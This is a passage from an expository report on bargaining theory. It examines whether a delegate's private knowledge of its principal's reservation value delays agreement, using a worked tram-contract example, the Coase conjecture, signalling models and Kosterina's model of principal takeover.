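# Delay in bargaining when only a delegate knows its principal's reservation value

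## The parties, their limits and what each of them knows

In delegated bargaining, one party has somebody else negotiate for it. A home owner sells through an estate agent, a company sends a division manager to settle a contract, a union sends its officers to meet management, and a government sends diplomats. The principal is the person or group being represented, who bears the consequences of the deal. The delegate bargains for the principal, and the opponent is the party the delegate bargains with. A principal made up of many people, such as the members of a union or the voters of a country, is called a constituency.

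Delegates often know better than their principals what the worst deal is that the principal should accept. Two branches of economics bear on whether this delays agreement. Bargaining theory starts from the puzzle of why two sides go through a dispute when both would be better off settling on the same terms without one, which *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) illustrates with strikes and lawsuits. Agency theory studies people who act for others while having interests of their own. Economists have only recently combined the two on this question. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, describes her model as, to her knowledge, the first to put a delegate into bargaining with incomplete information, and *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) studies a principal who can reach a third party only through an informed delegate.

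### One project, two possible costs

Suppose a city wants a tram line worth 100 to it, and a construction firm can build it. The city offers the firm a payment x and keeps 100 − x. The firm receives x and bears the cost of agreement c, which is what it spends to carry out the deal. This cost is 20 if the ground along the route is solid and 60 if it is soft. The firm's division manager, who does the bargaining, has read the soil survey and knows which it is. The firm's director, who is the principal, and the city know only that c is either 20 or 60. Without a deal, both sides get nothing.

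A principal's reservation value, or limit, is the worst terms at which agreement is still no worse for it than no agreement. The firm gains x − c from a deal, so its limit is a payment equal to its cost, which is 20 on firm ground and 60 on soft ground. The city's limit is a payment of 100. The room for agreement therefore runs from 20 to 100 on firm ground and from 60 to 100 on soft ground. A payment of 70, for example, leaves the city with 30 and the firm with 50 on firm ground or 10 on soft ground. Everyone involved knows that there is always room for agreement.

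This last feature means that doubt about whether a deal is worth having, a familiar explanation of failed bargains, cannot be the cause of any delay here. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller have private valuations and are unsure whether the buyer values the good more than the seller does, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade. Ausubel and colleagues give their own derivation of this result. But if both sides know for certain that a gain exists, a single fixed price is enough. For the tram line, a fixed payment of 70 would settle the matter on the first day whatever the survey says.

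Delay may come from the wish for a better deal. The city would much rather pay 25 than 70, and it does not know that the firm will not accept 25. So it may screen the firm by starting low and improving its offer step by step, expecting a firm with a cost of 20 to accept sooner than a firm with a cost of 60. The firm's side may let time pass to show that its cost really is 60, which is signalling.

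Either way, a deal loses value with each round of delay. The discount factor is the share of a deal's value left after one round, and in the tram case it is 0.9. On soft ground, the deal creates a gain of 40 for the two sides to share. This falls to 36 after one round of waiting, to 32.4 after two, and to less than half the original gain after seven. On firm ground the gain is 80, so the first round of waiting reduces it by 8, compared with 4 on soft ground. The firm's own loss also depends on the ground. With a payment of 70 on offer, the firm loses 5 by waiting a round on firm ground but only 1 on soft ground.

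Whoever has more to gain is therefore in more of a hurry. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, built a model on this fact. In it, a buyer and a seller delay making offers to show how strong their positions are, and those who expect large gains concede earlier. Delay can convey information only because the side with the tight limit loses less by waiting.

This report distinguishes delay, breakdown and stalling. Delay is time lost before an agreement that both sides could have made at once. Breakdown means that they never agree, so the whole gain of 40 or 80 is lost. It can happen without a long wait. In Cai and Cont's model in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (2001), a seller forbids her delegate to go below a minimum price, and a buyer who values the good at less than that minimum leaves without it, even though a lower price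 would have suited everyone. Stalling is delay that the delegate chooses because it serves the delegate and not the principal. The manager stalls if he turns down 70 on firm ground, with no better offer in prospect, because he would like to finish another job first. If the city offers 50 for three rounds while the ground is soft, and only then offers 70, there has been delay but the manager has not stalled.

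### Who knows the limit

Only the tram manager knows c. Knowledge can also be divided between a principal and a delegate in other ways, which are easy to mistake for this one.

Often the principal knows the limit and tells the delegate. For example, a home owner tells her estate agent that she would rather keep her house than sell it for less than 300,000. If he turns down 310,000, she can see that the offer beat her limit. She then has the information she needs to judge whether it was wise to hold out for more, though that is still a matter of judgement.

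The principal and delegate may also both know the limit from the start, like a president and a diplomat who have read the same official estimates of what a fishing treaty would cost their country. Neither has to rely on the other's word, whereas the home owner could falsely tell her agent that her limit is 320,000 to make him bargain harder. According to Kosterina, much of the earlier work on delegates in bargaining assumes that everyone has all the relevant information. In that work, the principal uses a delegate for toughness rather than expertise. It gains by committing itself to someone who will refuse offers it would have accepted, an idea she traces to Thomas Schelling in 1956.

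In the tram line case, only the delegate knows the limit, and the question is how this arrangement affects delay. Division managers are the natural example, because they know their own line of work better than the director does. But the same occupation can fall inside or outside this arrangement, depending on who has studied the matter. In Kosterina's paper, the diplomat knows more than the president about what a treaty will cost, for instance because environmental officials understand the consequences of an environmental agreement, and the house buyer's agent knows more than the buyer about what the house is worth.

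Finally, the delegate may know something other than the limit that the principal does not. A union negotiator may have a good idea of how much management is prepared to pay, while the members know only what they need. Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) centred their account of strikes on this gap in *Bargaining Theory, Trade Unions, and Industrial Strike Activity*. *Price Delegation with Learning Agents* analyses firms that let their salespeople set prices because the salespeople can find out what a customer would pay. In Cai and Cont's model, illustrated mainly by a car dealership, the delegate discovers the buyer's valuation and also has a private cost of effort, so the owner cannot tell how burdensome the delegate finds selling.

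The car dealer knows what the car cost her, so she can tell from the receipts whether the sale made money. Her only doubt is whether harder or cleverer bargaining would have brought in more. The construction director, by contrast, cannot even tell whether a signed contract for 50 has gained the firm 30 or lost it 10.

### Too eager or too reluctant

This matters mainly because a delegate may not want exactly what its principal wants. Kosterina models the difference by giving the delegate its own cost for the same agreement. A delegate whose cost is lower than the principal's is too eager, and will accept some payments that leave the principal worse off than no deal. If the delegate's cost is higher, it is too reluctant, and will refuse some payments that would have benefited the principal.

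If the manager gets personal credit worth 10 to him for landing the tram contract, he will sign for as little as 50 on soft ground, and the firm will lose 10 at that price. If instead his division is already overworked and another contract would be a burden equivalent to 15 for him, he will need at least 75 on soft ground. He will therefore refuse 70, a price at which the firm would have made 10. Both motives are realistic. Kosterina's division manager cares about the credit for securing a project. She also describes a public transit project that is unprofitable for the division in charge but attractive to the director, who values the government's goodwill. The same delegate may be too eager to sign at some costs and too reluctant at others.

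Union leaders can have political reasons to put off a settlement. In Ashenfelter and Johnson's account, leaders who cannot lower the members' expectations before the old contract runs out must either sign for less than the members expect or let a strike begin. If they sign, they risk losing the ratification vote and being accused of selling out. They therefore prefer the strike, even though Ashenfelter and Johnson judge it to be against the members' best interests, and they sign once lost pay has lowered expectations. This is stalling in the sense defined above, but the leaders' private knowledge concerns the employer's limit rather than the members', which suggests that a secret reservation value is not the only possible source of delay.

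A delegate's eagerness or reluctance to agree does not by itself determine how quickly a deal is made. In Kosterina's model, talks can be long even when the delegate is keener to agree than the principal is, because the principal can at any time set the delegate aside and bargain in person, a step known as a takeover. Speed is also no measure of how well a delegate serves the principal, since a quick deal may be a bad one, as the contract for 50 on soft ground shows.

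### Refusals that the principal cannot judge

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided the problems between principals and their agents into two kinds. With hidden action, the principal does not see what the agent does, as a patient cannot see how diligent a physician has been. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but does not know whether it was right, because the agent acted on an observation that the principal lacks. The tram director has a problem of hidden information. Even if she sits in the room and hears her manager refuse 50, she cannot tell whether he has saved the firm from a loss of 10 or delayed a gain of 30.

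In an invented example, the city offers 50 in every round and will never offer more. The director thinks the ground is equally likely to be firm or soft, and her manager equally likely to be loyal or a staller. A loyal manager accepts 50 at once if the ground is firm and refuses it if the ground is soft. A staller refuses it in the first round either way. Three of the four equally likely combinations produce a refusal, and in two of those three the ground is soft and the refusal is correct. After a refusal, the director should therefore believe there is a one in three chance that her manager is holding up a good deal, and if she overrules him and takes the 50, she will be wrong two times out of three.

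Asking him may not help, because a staller will report a cost of 60 whatever the survey's result. Arrow gives the example of production units in a planned economy, which understate how much they could produce because units thought to have less capacity get easier targets.

The manager's decisions are not much easier to judge in hindsight. The true cost becomes known only when somebody builds the tram line. A bad acceptance eventually shows up in the accounts, but if the talks break down there are no accounts to check. If agreement comes late and the ground proves firm, the manager can say that he was holding out for a better price, and sometimes this will be true. If offers can rise, refusing 50 today to get 60 in the next round raises the firm's gain on firm ground from 30 to 36 after discounting.

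Economists disagree about what causes such disputes. Ausubel and colleagues present private information as the standard explanation, in which bargainers have reason to misstate their limits and use costly disputes to make their claims credible. In Cai's (2000) *Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency*, the relation between an elected representative and the group he represents can cause severe inefficiency even when the two bargainers have no secrets from each other.

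The tram line example can separate two explanations for delay, the manager's secret and his own interests. If the manager has exactly the firm's interests but only he has seen the survey, any remaining delay is due to the secret. Any delay is due to his own interests if he keeps them but the director and the city have seen the survey too. Or delay may occur only when a delegate has both a secret and its own reason to use it.

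## Why a secret limit alone need not slow agreement

Suppose the tram manager is perfectly loyal, meaning he accepts a payment exactly when his director would if she had read the soil survey. Her ignorance then has no effect on the talks, as long as she leaves them to him. The city is in the same position as if the firm's owner knew the cost and bargained in person. Economists have studied that case since the 1980s, and their best-known result is that a secret limit by itself causes almost no delay.

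### The Coase conjecture

The result takes its name from Ronald Coase, who in 1972 considered how the US government might sell federal land. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, sets out the reasoning. Even though the government is the only seller, it can't get a monopoly price if it can change its price often enough. Once the keenest buyers have bought, it will want to cut the price to sell to the rest, and then cut it again. Buyers who foresee the cuts will refuse the first price, so the government has to start close to the lowest price it would ever charge.

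The city has the same problem, except that its offers rise. After a refusal, it thinks a cost of 60 is more likely and wants to offer more. The manager knows this, so he has a reason to refuse a low offer even when the ground is firm. He loses less by refusing when the rounds are shorter.

Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-Horizon Models of Bargaining with One-Sided Incomplete Information*, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986), in *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, proved versions of the conjecture. In the version that Ausubel and colleagues give, if rounds are short enough, the opening offer is as close as one likes to what the firm with the tightest limit needs, and agreement comes as soon as one likes. For the tram line, the city therefore opens just below 60 and the two sides settle almost at once, whatever the survey's result.

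Wolitzky explains why the city cannot raise its offers slowly over a year. If rounds are very short, the city would make thousands of offers in that year, and some would have almost no chance of being accepted. The city would do better to skip one of these and go straight to the next. It would pay slightly more in the unlikely event that the manager was about to accept the skipped offer, but everything that follows would happen one round sooner.

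Under the theorem's premises, the city makes all the offers, cannot commit to a final one, and can quickly replace a refused offer. The line is worth 100 to the city whatever the survey found. Three further premises are easier to overlook: everyone knows that a deal creates a gain of at least 40, the firm has no other use for its capacity, and the manager is sure that the city has not seen the survey.

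### Three offers for the tram line

Suppose the city believes the cost is 20 with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2. Each round lasts a month, and the discount factor is 0.9, as before. The city first offers 52.4, then 56 if the manager refuses, and finally 60 if the manager refuses again.

These numbers come from working backwards. The last offer is 60 because a high-cost firm accepts nothing less and the city has no reason to pay more. A low-cost firm would gain 40 from that offer. One round earlier, waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 to a low-cost firm, and its manager will accept any payment that gives the firm at least that much, so the city offers 56. In the round before that, the firm must gain 0.9 × 36 = 32.4, so the city offers 52.4. A high-cost manager refuses both of these earlier offers because they are below 60.

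| Round | Offer | Chance that the deal comes in this round | What the city keeps | Its value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 0.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.2 | 44 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.2 | 40 | 32.4 |

The first round ends in agreement with probability 0.6, although the cost is low with probability 0.8, because low-cost managers sometimes refuse the first offer. If they all took 52.4, a refusal would prove that the cost was 60, and the city would offer 60 next. A low-cost manager would then do better to refuse, since 60 a month later is worth 36 to the firm and 52.4 now is worth 32.4. So in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan, a low-cost manager accepts the first offer three times out of four. After a refusal, the two costs are equally likely, and the city offers 56, which any remaining low-cost manager accepts.

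Weighting the last column by the chances gives the city an expected gain of 42.96. Offering 60 at once would give it 40, and opening with 56 would give it 42.4, so haggling earns the city less than 3 more than offering 60 at once. The delay reduces the expected joint gain of 72 by 3.12.

The number of offers the city makes depends on μ, the probability it assigns to a low cost. Offering 60 at once leaves the city with 40. Offering 56 first leaves it with 44μ + 36(1 − μ), which is more than 40 only if μ exceeds 1/2. This cut-off is the same for every discount factor δ. The city adds a still lower opening offer only if μ exceeds (2 + δ)/(2(1 + δ)), which is about 0.763 when δ is 0.9 and falls towards 0.75 as rounds get shorter. A fourth offer would require μ to be above at least 0.875. With μ at 0.8, the city therefore makes at most three offers, however long each round lasts.

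This is why short rounds remove the delay. With daily rounds and the same monthly discounting, the offers become 59.72, 59.86 and 60, and the longest possible wait is two days. The city expects 40.11, and the waste falls to about 0.11. A low-cost firm still profits from the secret, getting almost 60 for work it would have done for 20, but the secret causes hardly any delay. Even if the city were 99 per cent sure that the cost was 20, the closed-form solution in Ausubel and colleagues implies that it would make at most seven offers, however short the rounds.

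Ausubel and colleagues see this as a problem for explaining real disputes. American strikes lasted about 40 days on average in the data they review, even though a union can change its demand every day. They mention one solution, which Oliver Hart proposed in 1989. If a strike costs little at first and becomes expensive only when the employer's inventory runs out, both sides have less reason to hurry at the start.

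### Waiting as a signal

Letting the manager make offers too does not by itself bring back delay. If he made all the offers, he would ask for 100 whether his cost was high or low, and the city would accept at once because no better offer would ever come. If the two sides took turns, a low-cost manager would reveal his cost by making a serious offer, so he would do better to make an absurd demand and wait for the city's next offer. In the equilibria that Ausubel and colleagues describe, agreement takes more rounds than when only the city makes offers, but the delay still vanishes as rounds get shorter.

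Delay returns when a bargainer can pause the negotiation. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), a bargainer who rejects an offer decides how long to wait before answering, and the other side cannot make a new offer in the meantime.

In a simplified version of the tram line case, the two sides split the gain equally once they both know it. Alternating offers lead to roughly this split when nobody has a secret and rounds are short. The payment would be 60 if the cost were known to be 20, and 80 if it were known to be 60. The city first offers 60. A low-cost manager accepts, and his firm gains 40. A high-cost manager, whose firm would gain nothing from 60, breaks off the talks and comes back later to ask for 80.

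The city will pay 80 only if a low-cost manager would not have waited as long. By imitating the high-cost manager he would gain 80 − 20 = 60 for his firm instead of 40, so after a wait of t rounds the two must be equal:

0.9^t × (80 − 20) = 60 − 20

This gives t of about 3.85 rounds, or nearly four months, by which time two thirds of the deal's value is left. The high-cost firm gets two thirds of 20, or 13.3, which is better than nothing. Shorter rounds do not reduce the delay, because the value lost while waiting is what makes the signal credible. With daily rounds, the manager stays away for about 115 rounds.

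In this example, signalling wastes less than monthly screening, about 2.67 in expectation against 3.12, because four firms in five settle immediately. But with daily rounds, the expected waste from screening falls to 0.11, while the waste from signalling does not change. The city expects 34.67 under signalling and slightly more than 40 under fast screening. The high-cost firm prefers signalling because screening leaves it with nothing.

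Something like this does seem to happen in labour disputes. Ausubel and colleagues cite a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors in Canada and the United Auto Workers, in which a union leader says that a month on strike might convince him that the company had no more to give, but five days would not.

A manager could not prove his firm's cost by waiting if delay were equally expensive for both kinds of firm. Suppose that each month of talks cost the firm a fixed 5 and that later payments lost none of their value. Getting 80 instead of 60 is worth an extra 20 to either kind of firm, so either manager would wait up to four months for it. Ausubel and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a model that Motty Perry published in 1986. A delegate's fee can also change how long he has to wait, because it changes what he personally loses by waiting.

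A more serious objection is that both sides have reason to end the silence early. Once the manager breaks off for 3.85 rounds, the city knows that his cost is 60, and both sides would gain by settling at 80 immediately. Ausubel and colleagues point out that if they could reopen the talks early, breaking off would no longer reveal the manager's cost, because a low-cost manager could do the same and collect 80 almost at once. In the tram case, the problem is worse if the director is free to step in. She does not know the cost, but she knows that 80 exceeds it either way, so the city could telephone her to settle.

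Cramton's model, in which each side has a secret, relies on the same kind of silence: a bargainer who has made an offer cannot improve it until the other side replies. He argues that improving one's own unanswered offer looks weak and encourages the other side to hold out for more. This is plausible for the city, which might well regret improving its own offer. However, he concedes that many other outcomes become possible once reputations of this sort matter, and he presents his equilibrium as only one of a continuum. Signalling by waiting could therefore cause long delay with a loyal delegate, but it requires both sides to hold off negotiating after they know what the deal should be.

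### Final offers and outside options

The other premises of the Coase conjecture can also fail, and some of these failures lead to breakdown instead of delay. If the city could bind itself to a final offer, it would offer 20, or a penny more, and never raise it. A low-cost manager would accept, giving the city an expected 0.8 × 80 = 64, more than the 42.96 it gets by haggling. The talks would end on the first day, but on soft ground there would be no tram line. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) lists a seller's choice of capacity and "smart" contracts among the devices that overturn the Coase result in recent models.

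The firm's alternatives can have the same effect. In Board and Pycia (2014), *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, a buyer can leave for another opportunity at any time, and the seller charges the monopoly price in every round. Suppose the tram firm can always take another job that earns it 5. A high-cost firm then needs 65 from the city, and the city will never offer more than that. Waiting a month for 65 is worth only 4.5 to the firm, so its manager takes the other job today. The city infers that any manager who stays has a low cost, so it has no reason to offer him more than 25. A low-cost manager foresees this and accepts 25 at once.

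So an outside option worth only 5 reduces the low-cost firm's gain from 32.4 to 5 and leaves the city without a line one time in five. There is still no delay. The manager had been able to hold out for more because he might have been a high-cost manager who was still bargaining, but high-cost managers now leave to take the outside option.

Whether delay occurs can depend on when the buyer's outside option becomes available. In *Delay in Selling to Buyers with Outside Options*, Chang (2016) assumes that the option arrives at a random time that only the buyer observes, and that its value varies between buyers and is unknown to the seller. Delay then reappears in the equilibrium that is best for the seller, even when the option usually arrives very soon. If the option is available from the start and the seller cannot commit, Chang finds no delay.

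In a related model, *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (*Econometrica*, May 2026) adds a small chance that either bargainer is committed to a fixed price. As this chance approaches zero, the buyer either accepts or leaves at once, which supports the conjecture's prediction about speed.

An outside option for the uninformed side works differently because it interferes with signalling. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* studies a seller who can stop the talks and sell elsewhere. A buyer with a tight limit is then less able to prove it by waiting. Some buyers with loose limits no longer accept the seller's offer immediately, and the option can leave the seller worse off.

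The known minimum gain of 40 also matters. If the cost could be anything from 0 to 100, each value equally likely, some deals would create almost no gain. There would still be an equilibrium in which the city concedes nearly everything at the start. With weekly offers and interest of 10 per cent a year, figures in Ausubel and colleagues imply an opening offer of about 95.8. But there would also be equilibria in which the city raises its offers very slowly, because a single hasty increase would make the manager expect the rapid concessions that Coase predicted. Long delay is therefore possible in this case, though the theory does not imply that it must happen.

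### When the city's value depends on the secret

So far the manager has learned from the survey only what the line will cost the firm. Suppose instead that he privately learns its quality. A sturdy line costs the firm 60 and is worth 100 to the city, while a flimsy one costs 20 and is worth 40. The city cannot tell which it would get, and again thinks the cheaper kind has probability 0.8. Both kinds are worth building, but no single price can now secure agreement for both kinds on the first day, because the firm needs at least 60 for a sturdy line and the city expects a line of unknown quality to be worth only 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52.

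Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang analysed this situation when the uninformed side makes all the offers, and Ausubel and colleagues summarise their result. With short rounds, delay vanishes only if the uninformed side's average value is at least as high as the informed side's highest cost. Here the average value is 52 and the highest cost is 60, so delay remains. Under their formula, the city first offers about 30, which half of the firms with a flimsy line accept. No other firm agrees until three quarters of the deal's value has been lost to delay, which takes about 13 months at the discount factor used here. The city then pays 60 to any firm that remains.

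A firm with a flimsy line gains 10 by accepting 30 now and the same amount, a quarter of 40, by waiting for 60. Among the firms that wait, one in three has a sturdy line, so the average line is worth exactly 60 to the city, which can then pay that price without an expected loss. Shortening the rounds does not change this delay, because the wait is needed to separate enough of the flimsy lines from the sturdy ones.

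Of the ways a loyal delegate's secret can cause delay, this one seems the hardest to dismiss, because it does not require anyone to be kept silent artificially and sellers often know things about quality that buyers care about. It applies when the delegate's information matters to both sides, as a hidden fault in a used car does. It does not apply to information such as the cost of digging through soft ground, which matters only to the firm.

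### When the survey may have leaked

The last premise is that the manager is sure the city does not know his cost. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005) drop this premise in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*. In their model, a seller makes all the offers, and a buyer with a high valuation thinks the seller may have found out that it is high. In the tram line example, this corresponds to a low-cost manager who suspects that somebody has shown the city the survey.

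They prove that delay must then occur by adding up what each side could be sure of getting if there were none. Suppose agreement always came quickly. A city that had seen a survey showing firm ground would offer barely more than 20 and get nearly the whole gain of 80. A city that had not seen it could do the same for a short while, also getting nearly 80 from a low-cost firm, and raise its offer to 60 if the manager kept refusing. But the manager of a low-cost firm could hold out for a short while too. If he thinks the city is equally likely to have seen the survey or not, holding out would get him a price of nearly 60 half of the time, which is worth about 20 to the firm on average. On firm ground the two sides would then expect about 100 in total, but the deal creates only 80, so agreement cannot always come quickly.

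An earlier version of the paper, Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2002), gives a simple picture of the delay. The city offers the same price, say 40, in every round. If it has not seen the survey, it is pretending that it has, and a low-cost manager who refuses is pretending that his cost is 60. Each gives in with some probability per round. Suppose an uninformed city thinks a low cost is less likely than not, so that it gives in by offering 60. With monthly rounds, a low-cost manager, whose firm gains 20 if he accepts 40, will wait for a possible gain of 40 only if he sees at least a one in nine chance that the city will switch to 60 in the next round. With daily rounds, he needs a chance of about one in 284 each day, or roughly one in ten over a month. Splitting the month into more rounds therefore leaves the monthly pace of concession nearly unchanged, and the delay remains.

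The proof that delay must occur applies to equilibria in which the manager interprets unexpected offers sensibly and, once one side's knowledge is revealed, both sides play as if it had been known from the start. Without such conditions, delay is avoidable. For example, if the manager took every low offer as proof that the city was bluffing, even a city that had seen the survey would have to pay well.

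The result is also fragile. Delay arises only if the manager thinks that the city may be certain of his cost. If the most confident city he can imagine is 99.9 per cent sure that the cost is 20, Feinberg and Skrzypacz find that delay vanishes again with short rounds, because even with that little doubt the city quickly raises its offers to 60. Real negotiators can hardly tell 99.9 per cent from certainty, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact boundary. Still, the argument gives a loyal manager a reason to keep the survey to himself, because the more people in the firm have read it, the more easily he can suspect that the city has read it too.

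## An informed delegate whom the principal can overrule

A loyal manager can settle quickly because his director leaves the talks to him, but few directors would promise to do that. If the talks drag on, or if the director suspects that he wants the contract for his own reasons, she can negotiate with the city herself, though she won't have read the soil survey.

Kosterina studies how this possibility affects the price and the speed of agreement. In her working paper, dated fall 2021, some equilibria lead to immediate agreement, often at a poor price for the principal, and others involve long delay. Her result about the price appears sound, but her result about delay fails when checked against the draft's own equations. A different kind of takeover does cause delay.

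### How the bargaining works

Kosterina sets the value of the project at 1, so a payment of 60 for the tram line becomes 0.6. From here on, c is the manager's cost of agreement and k(c) is the firm's. The manager knows c, while the director and the city know only how likely each value is. k is common knowledge and rises with c, so a job that is worse for the manager is also worse for the firm. The manager is too eager to sign when k(c) is above c and too reluctant when it is below c.

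At the start of each round, the director decides whether to send the manager or go herself. She cannot commit to this choice in advance. The city sees who has come and makes an offer x. That person either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses, which leads to another round.

The firm gains x − k(c) from a deal, whoever signs it. The manager gains x − c if he signs and nothing if the principal signs, because a manager who is bypassed gets no credit. Everyone discounts the future at rate r, and the analysis covers the limit as rounds become very short.

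The opponent makes all the offers. Kosterina defends this assumption for talks between unequal powers, citing the Paris Peace Conference after the First World War, where four victorious states drew up the main terms of the treaty with Germany. Her results therefore apply less well to two evenly matched firms that exchange proposals.

Managers with low costs accept sooner, so after any series of refusals the costs that remain possible are those above some cut-off θ. A director who takes over knows only that c is at least θ, so she expects the firm's cost to be E[k(c) | c ≥ θ], the average of k over the remaining costs. The city offers her that amount, and she accepts because she has no private information that could earn her a better offer later. A takeover therefore ends the talks at once, and on average the firm gains nothing from the deal.

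### The price with only one of them at the table

Suppose that every value of c between 0 and 0.8 is equally likely. The firm's cost is k(c) = 0.25 + 0.5c when c is below 0.5, and c otherwise. A manager with a cost of 0 would sign for 0.1 to get the credit, though the job costs the firm 0.25. The gap between the manager's cost and the firm's narrows as c rises and closes at 0.5.

If there were no director, the Coase conjecture would apply. The city would offer 0.8 almost at once, and every manager would accept. The firm's average cost is 0.478, so it would gain 0.322 on average, and the city would gain 0.2.

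Without the manager, no one in the bargaining would have private information, and the city would offer the director 0.478 and keep 0.522. The manager's private information is therefore worth 0.322 to the firm, but only if the manager does the bargaining.

Agreement is immediate in both cases. If the director's power to overrule her manager causes delay, the delay must come from combining an informed bargainer with an uninformed one.

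### Agreement at once, at many possible prices

Kosterina finds a range of equilibria without delay. In one, the director never sends the manager. In each of the others, she sends him once, the city makes him an offer, and she takes over immediately if he refuses. The offer can be any amount x at which the firm's cost k(x) is no higher than x. In the example, x can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Offer to the manager | Chance that he accepts | Offer to the director if he refuses | Firm's expected gain | City's expected gain |
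|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: she goes herself | – | 0.478 | 0 | 0.522 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.078 | 0.444 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.147 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 1 | – | 0.322 | 0.2 |

In the equilibrium with an offer of 0.5, a manager with a cost of 0.3 would like to hold out for more. But he knows that the director will bypass him if he refuses, and he fears losing the credit, so he accepts 0.5 even though the director would get 0.65 a moment later.

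The director steps in after a refusal because she expects the city to offer the manager 0.5 again, and a manager who has refused it once would refuse it again. The city has no reason to raise its offer to him. A third of the remaining managers would accept 0.6, but after another refusal the city would have to pay the director 0.70 instead of 0.65. By offering 0.6, the city would keep 0.333 on average, compared with 0.35 if it deals with her now.

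The city would like to open with a lower offer, such as 0.3, but this would fail. If managers with costs below 0.3 accepted, a refusal would mean that the cost was 0.3 or more. The director would then send the manager again, expecting an offer of 0.5, because the firm's cost averages only 0.45 across the managers who would accept it. A manager who foresees this second meeting refuses 0.3. The city therefore has to open with an offer that would actually lead the director to take over if the manager refused it.

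In the equilibrium where the director goes herself from the start, everyone expects her never to return to the manager after a refusal. The city's best offer to him would then be about 0.17. He would accept it if his own cost were below that, but the job would cost the firm 0.29 on average, so she does better not to send him.

The model does not determine which of these expectations the parties will hold. The city does best when the director always bargains in person, which is the worst outcome for the manager because he gets nothing. In the example, the firm does best when the offer to the manager is highest. But the gains of the firm and the city add up to 0.522 in every row of the table. In these equilibria, the director's power to overrule can cost the firm money but does not cause delay.

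### Why the offer can stay below the Coase price

The Coase price of 0.8 is still possible in this example because the firm and the manager have the same cost when c is high. Kosterina shows that it is no longer possible if the firm's cost exceeds the manager's by any amount at the highest values of c.

To see why, keep c between 0 and 0.8, but let the firm's cost be c + 0.1 for every c. Suppose everyone expects the city to offer the manager 0.8 sooner or later. Once refusals have ruled out values of c below 0.6, the manager's average cost is 0.7 and the firm's is 0.8. The director then gains nothing by sending him for 0.8, and she loses by it if more low costs have been ruled out, so she takes over.

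But then the offer cannot be 0.8. A manager with a cost below 0.6 knows that refusing 0.6 will lead to a takeover, so he accepts it, and the city need not pay more. The same reasoning applies to 0.6. Once costs below 0.4 have been ruled out, the managers who would accept 0.6 have an average cost of 0.5 and cost the firm 0.6. She takes over at that point instead, so the city need only offer 0.4. Two more steps bring the offer down to 0.2 and then to zero.

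So the director never sends the manager, and she signs a contract at the firm's average cost of 0.5. If she could promise to leave everything to him, the city would pay 0.8. She gets no benefit from her informed delegate because nobody believes she would keep trusting him after several refusals.

Delegation need not collapse completely. If the firm is at least as eager as the manager at some lower costs, the unravelling can stop there, and the highest possible offer equals the highest cost at which their interests coincide. If the manager is more reluctant than the firm at every cost, the director gains from any deal the manager would accept. She then has no reason to fear sending him, so the unravelling never starts and the Coase price remains possible.

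### The equilibria that are supposed to involve delay

Kosterina also describes equilibria in which agreement takes time even when rounds are very short. In these equilibria, a first group of delegates accepts the opening offer. In the example with k(c) = 0.25 + 0.5c, the city might open with 0.35, the firm's cost when the manager's cost is 0.2. Every manager with a cost up to 0.2, or one in four, accepts.

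If he refuses, the city begins gradual screening, raising its offer from 0.35 to 0.5. At each moment it offers k(θ), the firm's cost if the manager's cost is θ, the lowest still possible. Meanwhile, the director may take over at any time, at a rate Kosterina calls π. If θ reaches 0.5 without a deal, she takes over for certain and accepts 0.65. In another version, without the opening mass, the offer climbs from 0.25.

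If the director always sent the manager, the city would hurry through its offers, as Coase predicted. If she never sent him, she would settle with the city at once. Delay therefore requires her to choose at random whether to send him, which she will do only if either choice is worth the same to her. A takeover gains the firm nothing on average, so sending the manager must also gain it nothing, which means the offer he accepts must equal the firm's cost, k(θ).

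The manager gains k(θ) − θ by accepting. If he waits, the offer rises, but he loses interest and risks being bypassed. He is willing to accept only if the cut-off moves up at the speed

(r + π)(k(θ) − θ) / k′(θ),

where k′ is the slope of k. At a cut-off of 0.2, for instance, his gain is 0.15 and the slope is 0.5, so the cut-off rises at 0.3 times the sum of r and π.

The screening can end only where the firm's and the manager's costs are equal. The last manager to receive an offer expects a takeover next, which would leave him with nothing. If his offer k(θ) were above his cost, he would accept it, and so would managers with slightly higher costs. A delegate who is more eager than the principal at every possible cost therefore never causes this kind of delay.

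Kosterina uses this last result to interpret the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Negotiators whose preferences were close to the Supreme Leader's made little progress for years. In 2013 Hassan Rouhani became president and appointed Javad Zarif as foreign minister, and the parties reached an agreement in 2015. In her reading, a delegate more eager to agree had replaced a closely aligned one, and the equilibrium with delay disappeared. But a new president with different aims could explain the timing without any theory of delegation, so the case at most illustrates the result.

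She also finds that more patient parties delegate more and reach agreement more slowly, and that the opponent gains when the conflict of interest between principal and delegate shrinks. In an extension, the delegate keeps a share of his payoff when the principal signs the deal. The screening then covers a narrower range of costs and may disappear. She concludes that diplomats who care about an agreement for its own sake shorten the talks.

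### A check on the delay

All of this depends on the city being willing to raise its offers slowly. The calculation below uses the draft's equations to check whether it would be. The calculation is new, not a published refutation, and no later version or correction of the draft seems to be available.

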